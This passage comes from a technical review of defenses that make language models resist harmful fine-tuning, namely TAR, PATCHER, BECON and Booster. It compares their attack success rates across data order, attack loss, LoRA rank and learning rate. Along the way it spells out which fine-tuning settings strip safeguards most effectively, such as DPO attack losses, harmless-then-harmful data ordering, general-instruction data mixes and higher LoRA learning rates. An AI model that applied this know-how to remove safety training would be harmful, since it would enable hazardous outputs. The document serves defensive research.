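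They draw the switching point from a Beta(6, 3) distribution, which gives values between 0 and 1 with a mean of $6/(6+3)=2/3$. In a 64-step attack, the switch comes at about step 43 on average, leaving about 21 steps of hazardous text. The standard deviation is about 0.15, or between nine and ten steps, so the model is trained on switches at many different points. The table compares TAR's WMDP accuracy after attack without and with this adversary in training.

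| Training set | All 26 attacks (%) | Mixed-order attacks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the mixed-order adversary | 44.9 | 58.7 |
| With the mixed-order adversary | 35.2 | 29.7 |

The large drop in the last column is expected, since the defender trained against mixed-order attacks. Only two of the 26 attacks are of this type, and removing them from the averages shows that accuracy under the other 24 also fell, from about 43.8% to 35.7%. These 24 attacks account for roughly three-quarters of the overall improvement.

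One possible reason is that the new adversary adds more than one kind of attack. TAR computes its loss at several points along each run, and before the switch the model has trained only on harmless text. The points before the switch therefore act as short, harmless fine-tuning runs, which the biosecurity training set otherwise lacks. The hazardous phase then starts from weights that have already changed, so the model has to resist hazardous training from a wider range of starting points. Tamirisa and colleagues did not test these explanations.

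They take the result as evidence that a defender can patch specific vulnerabilities, and it does show that one patch worked without making TAR worse on average. But the defender added the adversary after seeing such attacks succeed, so the low score against them is little evidence about attacks that nobody has tried yet. TAR's resistance to LoRA and to some learning rates was still uneven after the patch.

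Later patches might also work less well than the first. If the defender draws all configurations equally often, going from four to six reduces each original configuration's share from a quarter to a sixth. That did no visible harm here, but nobody repeated the process until it stopped helping.

The paper is also inconsistent about the order used in the tests. Its tables label the test attacks harmless-then-hazardous, like the simulated ones, but its main text describes hazardous text for the first 40% of the steps and harmless text for the rest. If the tables are right, the test is a longer version of an attack from training. The results would be stronger evidence that resistance carries over if the main text is right, because training against one order would then have protected the model against the reverse.

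PATCHER's results suggest that an attack is more dangerous when the harmless data comes first. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports attacks with 1,600 steps on GSM8K and 400 on harmful examples, in both orders. The standard attack contains the same proportion of harmful examples but mixes them with the GSM8K problems. The figures are average ASR over three sets of harmful requests.

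| Order of the attack data | Baseline ASR (%) | PATCHER ASR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed together | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| Harmless, then harmful | 44.5 | 30.8 |
| Harmful, then harmless | 30.2 | 21.9 |

Putting the harmless data first makes the attack somewhat weaker against the baseline but stronger against PATCHER, whose ASR rises by about 10 percentage points. PATCHER's simulated attacks contain only harmful examples, so, like the early TAR, it was never trained against this sequence. The reverse order barely changes PATCHER's score. According to the paper, the two orders differ because a final harmless phase partly restores safety, whereas the damage accumulates when the harmful phase comes last.

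The order of examples within a single dataset can also matter. After fixing a shuffling bug in TAR's first release, Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR's resistance beyond 500 steps varied with that order.

### Harmful data from another source

PATCHER's simulated attacks use harmful examples from BeaverTails, a collection of requests paired with safe and unsafe answers. The test attacks use either unseen BeaverTails examples or one of two other collections, PKU-SafeRLHF and Toxic-DPO. The table gives the ASR on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and on harmful requests from BeaverTails.

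| Attack data | AdvBench: baseline (%) | AdvBench: PATCHER (%) | BeaverTails: baseline (%) | BeaverTails: PATCHER (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | 56.0 | 18.2 | 38.8 | 18.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 37.1 | 29.8 | 18.8 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 | 71.4 | 25.2 | 15.7 |

On AdvBench, PATCHER's ASR is about two-thirds lower than the baseline's when the attacker uses BeaverTails, the dataset used in PATCHER's training. With PKU-SafeRLHF, the reduction is nearly half. The same research group built both datasets, so they may well be similar. With Toxic-DPO, the reduction is only 6%, less than the variation between repeated runs.

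PATCHER does much better on BeaverTails than on AdvBench, even though the attacked models are the same. After a Toxic-DPO attack, it complies with 71.4% of AdvBench requests but only 15.7% of BeaverTails requests. The defender's safe answers come from data based on BeaverTails, so the safeguard may work best on requests like those it was trained to refuse. Choosing new attack data for training may not be enough if the defender's examples stay narrow.

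Averaging over sets of requests can hide differences between them. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports that PATCHER's average reduction under Toxic-DPO, relative to the best competing defense on each set, is 19.8%. The individual reductions are 6% on AdvBench, 38% on BeaverTails and 16% on HEx-PHI, a third set of harmful requests.

Hossain and colleagues also tested attacks with harmful data in other languages and "jailbreak-tuning", in which the harmful training examples include jailbreak prompts. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most severe of their nine attacks. Neither TAR nor PATCHER simulates jailbreak-tuning in training, so any resistance to it would have to come from training on plainer examples.

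### Harmless data and the size of the dataset

In PATCHER's standard test attack, 200 of the 1,000 examples are harmful and the other 800 are maths problems from GSM8K. Replacing the maths problems with other harmless data changes the result considerably.

| Harmless part of the attack data | Baseline ASR (%) | PATCHER ASR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (maths) | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 48.7 | 36.2 |
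| Alpaca (general instructions) | 48.8 | 42.8 |

The baseline's ASR hardly changes, while PATCHER's doubles with Alpaca. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* attributes this to general instructions, which resemble the harmful examples more than maths problems do and so interfere more with the safety training. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) provides some support. In its experiments, models became easier to jailbreak when the fine-tuning data resembled their safety training data, even if the fine-tuning data were entirely harmless.

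The PATCHER result has another possible explanation. Before any safety training, the experimenters had fine-tuned the base model on Alpaca to teach it to follow instructions. An attack that includes Alpaca therefore reuses data the model saw before the safeguard existed, and may move the weights back towards that earlier model. This can't fully explain the result, because Code-Alpaca also raises PATCHER's ASR. Whatever the explanation, a defender who simulates attacks using only harmful examples can miss the effect of the harmless ones.

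The share of harmful examples has less effect on the comparison between PATCHER and the baseline. Averaged over the shares tested, PATCHER's attack success rate (ASR) was 59% lower than the baseline's on AdvBench, and 44% and 48% lower on the other two datasets. The benefit was clearest when between 5% and 50% of the examples were harmful.

PATCHER gradually becomes less effective as the attack dataset grows. Averaged over the sizes tested, its ASR on AdvBench was 42.9% lower than the baseline's. The paper suggests that gradients vary more between batches in a large dataset, so the attack follows a noisier path and is more likely to find a weak direction that the simulated attacks missed. Larger datasets may also teach the model to comply with a wider range of requests because they contain more distinct harmful examples. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but either would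 be a reason to vary the number of distinct examples in simulated attacks as well as the number of steps.

### The attacker's loss

An attacker can also use the same examples with a different loss. TAR and PATCHER simulate attacks with cross-entropy, the usual next-word prediction loss, which raises the probability of the harmful answers. Cross-entropy has no term for the safe answers, so they become less likely only as a side effect.

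Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs of answers. Developers normally use it to make a model favour the better answer in each pair, but an attacker can label the unsafe answer as the better one. For a request $x$ with unsafe answer $y^+$ and safe answer $y^-$, the attacker minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

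where $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of an answer under the current weights, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it under a fixed reference model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss holds the model to the reference. The loss falls when the unsafe answer becomes more likely, and also when the safe answer becomes less likely. An attack can therefore make progress on this loss even if the defense keeps the unsafe answers from becoming much more likely.

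*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* tests attacks that begin with either DPO or a simpler alternative, gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the model's own refusals without using harmful answers. The attacks then switch to ordinary cross-entropy training, for 2,000 steps in total.

| Attack loss | Baseline ASR (%) | PATCHER ASR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
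| Cross-entropy throughout | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| Gradient ascent for 200 steps, then cross-entropy | 21.3 | 28.1 |
| Gradient ascent for 500 steps, then cross-entropy | 36.5 | 29.9 |
| DPO with $\beta=0.1$, then cross-entropy | 46.8 | 44.6 |
| DPO with $\beta=0.5$, then cross-entropy | 40.7 | 42.1 |

DPO removes nearly all of PATCHER's average advantage with $\beta=0.1$ and all of it with $\beta=0.5$, even though neither attack is stronger than the standard one against the baseline. With $\beta=0.5$, PATCHER still does better than the baseline on AdvBench (28.4% compared with 41.2%) but worse on the other two sets of requests. After 200 steps of gradient ascent, PATCHER does worse than plain safety training. The paper describes PATCHER as robust to gradient ascent, which is true in comparison with the more elaborate defenses tested there, all of which had an ASR near 80% or above.

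To explain the DPO result, the paper tracks the log-probabilities of safe and unsafe answers during the attack. On the PATCHER model, the log-probability of unsafe answers did not converge, while the log-probability of safe answers fell sharply after 500 steps. Under cross-entropy attacks, safe answers stay likely. The paper concludes that the two losses push the weights in different harmful directions, and that PATCHER has learned to resist only the one it trained against. This conclusion fits the DPO loss, which rewards making safe answers less likely. The measurements do not show whether training against DPO would make the model resist DPO attacks.

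TAR's refusal training already uses DPO, but in the defender's loss, where it rewards the model for still preferring refusals after an attack. The simulated attackers and the attackers in TAR's own tests use only cross-entropy, so those tests cannot reveal a weakness like PATCHER's.

The paper suggests that future versions of PATCHER could simulate attacks with a combination of losses. TAR's success with the mixed-order adversary makes this plausible, but that adversary only rearranged text that the defender already had. A DPO attacker also needs safe answers whose probability it can lower, and in the PATCHER tests the model under attack generated these answers. To simulate that attack closely, a defender would have to generate new safe answers as the model changes during training.

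## Full-parameter and low-rank attacks

TAR and PATCHER simulate attackers who can change every weight. Many people fine-tune with LoRA instead because it needs much less memory, and an attacker can do the same. A defender therefore needs to know whether resistance to one kind of attack carries over to the other.

### How LoRA changes the weights

LoRA keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the scaled product of two thin matrices:

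$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $B$ is $m$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $n$. The rank $r$ is a small number such as 16, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the update. The optimizer trains only $A$ and $B$. Normally $A$ starts with small random entries and $B$ with zeros, so fine-tuning begins from exactly the original model.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 entries each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as full fine-tuning. This percentage grows in proportion to the rank, reaching 6.25% at rank 128. The memory for Adam's running averages is the same percentage of what full fine-tuning needs.

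LoRA can still change all 16.8 million weights, because $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, but it can't change them independently. Every row of the update is a linear combination of the 16 rows of $A$.

### Why full-parameter attacks do not cover LoRA

A model trained against full-parameter attacks may still be vulnerable to LoRA, even though full-parameter fine-tuning could in principle produce any weights that LoRA produces. If the model stayed safe after every possible weight change up to some size, it would also resist LoRA updates up to that size. Simulated attacks don't guarantee this, because each one follows a single path from the defended weights, and the defender trains only against points on the paths that the simulated optimizer takes.

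LoRA takes a different path from the first step. Let $G$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to $W$, and let $s=\alpha/r$. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of $\eta$, a full-parameter step changes $W$ by $-\eta G$. In LoRA's first step, $A$ receives no gradient because $B$ is zero. Only $B$ moves, by $-\eta s\,GA^\top$, which changes $W$ by

$$\Delta W=-\eta s^2\,GA^\top A$$

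Multiplying by $A^\top A$ keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the rows of $A$. At rank 16, those rows are 16 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, so on average they capture 16/4,096 of the gradient's squared length. The cosine of the angle between the LoRA step and the full-parameter step is therefore about $\sqrt{16/4096}=1/16$, so the two steps are initially about 86 degrees apart. The paths can become more alike later, as training also updates $A$.

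Attackers often use higher learning rates with LoRA, because the same rate moves the weights less at first. Adam's first step moves each entry of $B$ by about $\eta$. For a matrix with 4,096 columns, common software draws the starting entries of $A$ from between −1/64 and 1/64. At rank 32 with $s=1$, the first step then moves a typical weight in $W$ by about $\eta/20$.

Raising the learning rate can increase the size of the update more in LoRA than in full-parameter fine-tuning. Once both LoRA matrices have moved from their starting values, part of their product grows with the square of the learning rate. If they still move in the same directions, raising the rate fivefold makes the total update between 5 and 25 times as large. A LoRA attack can therefore look harmless at one rate and succeed at a slightly higher one.

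### TAR and PATCHER under LoRA attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR resisted parameter-efficient attacks unevenly, and it may have failed completely against some of them. Its average accuracy of 35.2% after the 26 biosecurity attacks would be nearly the same if six had recovered all the restricted knowledge and the other twenty none. The averages for the other two subjects, over 24 attacks, are consistent with fewer complete recoveries, about two for chemical security (27.1%) and four for cybersecurity (28.6%).

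*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested a TAR refusal safeguard on Llama-2-7B against LoRA attacks that used only harmful examples. After five epochs (passes through the attack data) at a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 42.6% of 699 malicious questions, as judged by a moderation model, compared with 1.0% to 13.0% for the other four defenses. This is further evidence of TAR's weakness, but LoRA may not be the cause. TAR also did worse than its competitors under full-parameter attacks in the PATCHER tests, and in both cases a research group other than its developers had retrained it.

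PATCHER's results allow a closer comparison because *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* tests the same defenses against both kinds of attack. The table gives the average ASR for PATCHER, plain safety training (the baseline) and Booster (the one-step defense).

| Attack | Learning rate | Baseline ASR (%) | Booster ASR (%) | PATCHER ASR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
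| Full-parameter | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 51.1 | 54.9 | 20.9 |
| Full-parameter | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.4 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 67.5 | 62.7 | 61.0 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 8.9 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 73.9 | 74.2 | 63.3 |

The LoRA attacks at the lower learning rate are too weak to be informative. At the higher learning rate, PATCHER's attack success rate is 10% lower than the baseline's at rank 32 and 14% lower at rank 128. Under the standard full-parameter attack, it is 59% lower.

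Most of this loss seems to come from the learning rate. When a full-parameter attack uses the same higher rate, PATCHER's advantage over the baseline is only 19%. The rank-32 attack is about as strong against the baseline as a full-parameter attack at $1\times10^{-4}$ (ASRs of 67.5% and 70.2%), and PATCHER's advantage under that full-parameter attack was 16%. LoRA may therefore weaken PATCHER a little further, but the differences are only a few percentage points and the results have no measure of spread.

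The experiment shows that PATCHER's long simulated attacks can lose most of their benefit under LoRA. At rank 32 and the higher rate, PATCHER's ASR is less than two percentage points below Booster's.

### BECON, a defense trained through LoRA

Nguyen and colleagues' BECON uses LoRA during the defender's own training. The defender trains rank-32 matrices for 20 epochs, then merges them into the model by adding their scaled product to the original weights. The released model has no separate LoRA matrices, so an attacker can't undo the defense by deleting them.

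At each update, BECON trains the model to give safe answers and simulates one step on harmful data. If $\mathcal{L}_H$ is the loss on that data, the simulated step changes the weights to

$$\theta_{\text{pert}}=\theta-\rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\|}$$

where $\rho$ is the length of the step. BECON penalizes the drop in harmful loss from $\theta$ to $\theta_{\text{pert}}$, giving more weight to the examples whose loss changes most. For a small step, the drop is about $\rho\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\|$, so the penalty favours a plateau where the gradient is small. Two further terms try to make the curvature of the harmful loss very uneven, which can slow gradient descent.

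The simulated step lowers the harmful score more than the curvature terms do. In a LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B with 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems, the harmful score was 23.9% after plain safety training. Adding only the curvature terms reduced it to 20.1%, adding only the simulated step reduced it to 10.4%, and adding both reduced it to 3.7%.

Training through LoRA creates the opposite coverage problem. The gradient for $B$ is $s\,GA^\top$, which can be small even when $G$ is large if most of $G$ lies outside the directions in $A$. The gradient for $A$ is $s\,B^\top G$, which can be small for a similar reason. If BECON computes its plateau only for the trainable matrices, as its set-up suggests, an attacker who changes all the weights could still find a steep direction.

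Nguyen and colleagues tested this with full-parameter attacks on the merged Llama-2-7B model, using 100 harmful examples. The harmful score stayed between 0.7% and 1.1% at learning rates from $1\times10^{-6}$ to $7\times10^{-6}$, then rose to 4.9% at $1\times10^{-5}$. When they varied the number of epochs instead, the score rose from 0.9% after one epoch to 5.9% after five. These results suggest that some resistance carries over from LoRA training to full-parameter attacks.

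The attacks were very short, though. Assuming the batch size of 16 used elsewhere in the paper, 100 examples give about 7 steps per epoch, or 35 in five epochs. At a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$, 35 AdamW steps can move each weight by at most about 0.00035. PATCHER's standard test attack runs for 2,000 steps at that rate, which can move each weight by up to about 0.02. The full-parameter sweeps also include no undefended model or competing defense for comparison, so the low scores may partly reflect weak attacks. In both sweeps, the highest scores come at the strongest settings, with no sign of levelling off.

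The LoRA sweeps go much further and include other defenses. The table shows the harmful score after five epochs.

| LoRA learning rate | TAR (%) | Booster (%) | BECON (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 28.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | 42.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 56.1 | 34.5 | 34.3 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 55.8 | 49.1 | 47.9 |
| $5\times10^{-4}$ | 54.1 | 55.7 | 54.8 |
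| $1\times10^{-3}$ | 54.9 | 56.2 | 54.5 |

As in the PATCHER tests, resistance falls sharply between learning rates of $1\times10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$. It also falls with more epochs. At $1\times10^{-5}$, BECON's harmful score rises from 1.0% after five epochs to 27.5% after 20 and 50.2% after 50. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. Their theory of why it slows fine-tuning assumes full-batch gradient descent, but the attacks use AdamW, which largely cancels out the size of the gradient.

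BECON and Booster are too close to rank from these results, most of which come from a single random seed. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated two of the attacks with three seeds, BECON's scores varied by only a few points. The scores of RepNoise, a defense that pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards noise, ranged from 9.6% to 46.2% under a single attack.

Results for Booster also suggest that success against LoRA attacks may not carry over to full-parameter attacks. Two research groups tested it with 200 harmful examples, 800 maths problems and a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$. Nguyen and colleagues trained and attacked Llama-2-7B with LoRA, and Booster cut the harmful score from 23.9% to 9.1%. Under PATCHER's full-parameter attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Booster's ASR was slightly higher than the baseline's. The two tests also differ in model, number of steps and safety metric,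 so the use of LoRA can't fully explain the difference in results.

### Harmless fine-tuning with LoRA

A defense that weakens LoRA attacks could also make it harder for honest users to adapt the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* raises this concern after measuring GSM8K maths accuracy on attacked models. At the same learning rate, the model defended with PATCHER scored 29.6% after full-parameter fine-tuning, 16.6% after rank-32 LoRA and 20.0% after rank-128 LoRA. The paper suggests that low-rank updates may be too limited to teach new tasks to a model trained to be insensitive to constrained weight changes.

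This test's fine-tuning data included harmful examples, so the test measures an honest user's experience only indirectly. The baseline results also cast doubt on the explanation.

| LoRA rank | Learning rate | Baseline accuracy (%) | Booster accuracy (%) | PATCHER accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 16.0 | 8.0 | 16.6 |
| 32 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 9.0 | 2.4 | 19.1 |
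| 128 | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 16.0 | 4.3 | 20.0 |
| 128 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 10.4 | 3.6 | 23.0 |

The baseline has no training against weight changes, yet its accuracy is lower than PATCHER's in every row. Attributing PATCHER's low accuracy after LoRA to its simulated attacks therefore requires further evidence. Booster fits the paper's explanation better because it scores well below the baseline throughout.

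Training against simulated attacks doesn't always make harmless LoRA fine-tuning less effective, though it may do so for some tasks and implementations. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned with LoRA on maths problems alone. It reached 12.2% on GSM8K after plain safety training, 16.5% with Booster and 16.0% with BECON. In a separate comparison, also after harmless LoRA fine-tuning, BECON was less accurate than a model with no added defense on maths (16.0% against 18.2%), almost the same on sentiment analysis, and more accurate on news classification (88.5% against 84.1%).

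### Simulating both forms of attack

A defender could include LoRA attacks in TAR or PATCHER without changing the outer loop, because both methods need only the attack vector. For a LoRA attack, this is $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ for each chosen matrix. At rank 16, storing $A$ and $B$ takes less than 1% of the space of a full-sized update to the same matrix.

None of the defenses discussed here trains against both full-parameter and LoRA attacks. TAR and PATCHER simulate full-parameter attacks, while BECON trains through LoRA. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* describes AntiDote as training against LoRA updates generated by a second network. A fair test of mixing the two kinds of attack would hold total compute fixed, because adding LoRA attacks would otherwise increase the amount of training as well as the variety of attacks.

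The simulated LoRA attacks would need higher learning rates than the full-parameter attacks. The defender could choose LoRA learning rates at which both kinds of attack have the same effect on an ordinary safeguard.

If the defender reused the same random starting matrix $A$, every simulated LoRA attack would begin in the same few directions. Drawing a new $A$ for each attack avoids this, but at rank 16, spanning all 4,096 input directions of a weight matrix takes at least 256 draws. PATCHER computes only 15 attack vectors in its standard training, so LoRA attacks at that frequency would begin in at most 240 directions. TAR runs new attacks at each of its 750 updates for hazardous knowledge, so it could cover far more.

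## How long and strong the simulated attack should be, and whether to raise it gradually

After choosing the data, optimizer and form of a simulated attack, a defender has to decide how long to run it. If the attack is too short, it may leave the safeguard in place, so the defense has nothing to correct. A longer attack takes more compute and may damage the model so badly that no real attacker would want the result.

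### Steps, distance and harm

An attack can be strong because it takes many steps, moves the weights a long way, or makes the model much more harmful. These often occur together, but not always.

PATCHER's simulated attacks can move each weight about as far as TAR's, at most 0.003 compared with 0.0026. They run for 300 steps and TAR's for only 64, but PATCHER uses a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$, a quarter of TAR's higher rate. TAR's attack processes more examples, 4,096 to PATCHER's 1,200, because it uses batches of 64 instead of 4.

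An attack that moves the model's weights further does not always make the model more harmful. In experiments from *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, attacks with learning rates below $3\times10^{-5}$ did not produce harmful models, while rates around $5\times10^{-4}$ often produced models that no longer wrote fluently.

More steps can even reduce harm. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned defended models on harmful examples for 3,375 steps and tested them at 21 points during training. One was Qwen3-8B protected by VAA, a defense that trains the model under small weight changes. At the highest learning rate, its harmfulness rose to 0.363 on a scale from 0 to 1, then fell to 0.241 by the end. Its average accuracy on four general tests fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, so the later steps were probably breaking the model.

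Attack length is the easiest of the three to set, and most papers report only that. A defender who also records the norm of the attack vector and the model's safety and usefulness scores after the attack can tell whether a longer simulated attack does more harm.

### Booster's single step

The weakest simulated attack is a single fine-tuning step on harmful data. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses one to protect models that a company fine-tunes on its customers' data. It appeared a month after TAR, which used 64-step attacks, so simulated attacks have not simply grown longer over time.

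Huang and colleagues first fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on two kinds of data. Harmful examples quickly lowered the model's loss on harmful answers and made it comply with harmful requests, while sentiment-analysis examples did neither. They concluded that a defense should slow the fall in harmful loss. Booster therefore minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\lambda\big[\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_{\text{pert}})\big]$$

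where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers, $\mathcal{L}_H$ is the loss on harmful ones and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. $\theta_{\text{pert}}$ stands for the weights after the same kind of normalized harmful step that BECON later used.

Each Booster update uses three gradients: one on safe answers, one on harmful answers at the current weights, and one on harmful answers after the simulated step. Like TAR, Booster treats the simulated step as a constant when it computes the update. The penalty pushes the harmful loss up at the shifted weights and down at the current ones. Lowering the harmful loss at the current weights alone would make the released model more compliant, so the loss on safe answers has to counteract this effect.

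Normalizing the gradient fixes the length of the simulated step, which can be tiny. When *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* tuned Booster for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best step length was 0.02. An AdamW attack at a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$ moves nearly every weight by $10^{-5}$ on its first step. Across 1.5 billion weights, that is a total distance of about $10^{-5}\times\sqrt{1.5\times10^9}\approx0.39$, roughly 20 times as far as Booster's whole simulated attack. The harmful loss may stay flat beyond the simulated step, but the objective doesn't require it to.

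This may be why Booster did no better than plain safety training under PATCHER's full-parameter test attack. Zloczower and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. They tested six defenses against LoRA attacks on four models at three learning rates. Two of these defenses, Booster and CTRAP, simulate a single harmful step, though CTRAP trains the model to break down after that step instead of resisting it. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 for harmfulness, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

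CTRAP's intended breakdown was also mild in one of these runs. On Zephyr-7B-beta at the highest rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while general accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%.

Zloczower and colleagues report that all 72 defended models were more harmful at the end of the attack than at release. This counts any increase, and the smallest was only 0.022, but the average was 0.372. They did not test TAR or PATCHER, so their results are more informative about defenses built around one step or a small weight change than about longer simulated attacks.

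### Attacks of 8 to 64 steps

Tamirisa and colleagues trained biosecurity versions of TAR with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then ran a 1,000-step attack on each. In every case the attacker's loss stayed high for a while before falling. Longer simulated attacks made this plateau higher and longer.

Resistance can last much longer than the simulated attack. In a 1,000-step attack at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ on the model trained against 64-step attacks, the attacker's loss never fell below 7. A model protected by LLMU, an unlearning method that simulates no attacks, lost its protection in under 20 steps.

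At a loss of 7, the model gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a geometric-average probability of about $e^{-7}\approx0.0009$. A model this poor at predicting biology text can hardly write it, so a high plateau shows that the attacker's training has failed, but not whether the model has kept its other abilities.

The comparison also changes more than the length of the attack. TAR computes its loss at several points along each attack, for example every fourth step. At that spacing, an 8-step attack supplies two points and a 64-step attack supplies sixteen. If every version received the usual 750 defense updates, the total number of attack steps rose from 6,000 to 48,000. Some of the benefit of longer attacks may therefore come from the extra points or the extra compute. The distinction matters when deciding how to use a fixed budget, though a defender who only wants more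 resistance may not care about it.

The later parts of the test are also less reliable, because TAR's resistance beyond 500 steps varies with the order of the attack data. Rosati and colleagues broke TAR on another Llama model after 66 steps. Both findings are reasons not to assume that TAR will always withstand 1,000 steps.

Long simulated attacks also need a suitable loss. In TAR's training, raising the attacker's loss disrupted only the first few steps of the attack. Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring (MLAC), a 2023 method for small language models, also raises the attacker's loss and simulates several attack steps. Tamirisa and colleagues cite it as earlier evidence that longer simulated attacks help. But after attack, their adaptation of MLAC to Llama-3-8B answered 50.6% of hazardous biology questions correctly, compared with 35.2% for TAR, and it had lower general accuracy before attack.

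### PATCHER's 300-step attacks

TAR runs a fresh attack for every defense update, so making its attacks longer quickly increases the compute needed for training. PATCHER runs far fewer attacks and uses each one for many updates.

1. The defender copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for 300 steps.
2. The defender subtracts the original weights from the attacked ones. The difference is the attack vector $\delta$.
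3. The defender returns to the original weights and makes 1,000 updates on safe answers, with $\delta$ held fixed. At each update, it computes the loss both at the current weights $\theta$ and at $\theta+\delta$.
4. The defender discards $\delta$ and starts again from the newly defended weights. It completes 15 of these loops.

The loss in step 3 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+\tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

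The first term trains the model to give safe answers with the attack's displacement in place. The second keeps it safe without that displacement, which TAR leaves largely to the initial safeguard. PATCHER makes 15,000 defense updates with only 4,500 attack steps. The drawback is that $\delta$ becomes outdated as $\theta$ changes.

The method works only if resistance to one attack vector carries over to the next, because a real attacker will not reproduce any of the 15. The paper finds that the loss on safe answers during a simulated attack rises more slowly in later loops, and eventually more slowly than in a model with plain safety training. Each attack draws new random batches from the same harmful dataset, so this is evidence that resistance carries over between similar attacks. The loss on harmful answers also stays higher than in the plain model, even though PATCHER's objective does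 not include them.

The main test attack lasts 2,000 steps, almost seven times as long as the simulated ones, and makes eight passes through its 1,000 examples. The baseline received the same number of safety updates as PATCHER but no simulated attacks. On AdvBench, the attack success rate is 56.0% for the baseline and 18.2% for PATCHER, a difference of 37.8 percentage points, which the paper reports as a 67.5% reduction relative to the baseline. On HEx-PHI, the rate is 58.6% for the baseline and 26.5% for PATCHER.

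PATCHER helps less on the larger models. On AdvBench, it lowers the attack success rate from 56.2% to 33.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 90.7% to 56.4% for Llama-3-8B, relative reductions of about 41% and 38%.

The size of the benefit also depends heavily on which language model judges the answers. The main results use Qwen3-Max, but the paper also reports results from four other judges. The table gives the average ASR over the three sets of requests.

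| Judge | Baseline ASR (%) | PATCHER ASR (%) | Relative reduction (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1 | 20.9 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6 | 16.9 | 22 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4 | 15.7 | 27 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5 | 10.2 | 24 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 26 |

PATCHER has the lowest average under every judge, as the paper reports. But under the other four judges, it beats the baseline by only 3 to 6 percentage points, or 1.0 to 1.6 times the standard deviation of its own scores. On AdvBench alone, the relative reduction drops from 67.5% to 28–30%.

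A human check gives some support to Qwen3-Max. A student labelled 200 AdvBench answers and agreed with Qwen3-Max on 42 of the 54 it marked as harmful. Qwen3-Max missed nine others that the student labelled harmful. The paper doesn't compare the other judges with these labels or give the agreement for each defense, so we can't tell from this check which estimate is closest. The simulated attacks probably help, but the headline figure may greatly overstate how much.

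PATCHER kept its advantage over the baseline in longer test attacks, as measured by Qwen3-Max. Across the test lengths in the paper, its attack success rate on AdvBench was on average 51.4% below the baseline's, and the gap stayed fairly steady. However, every test used the same number of examples, so a longer attack meant more passes through the same data. An attacker with new data at every step could be harder to resist.

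### Why longer simulated attacks help

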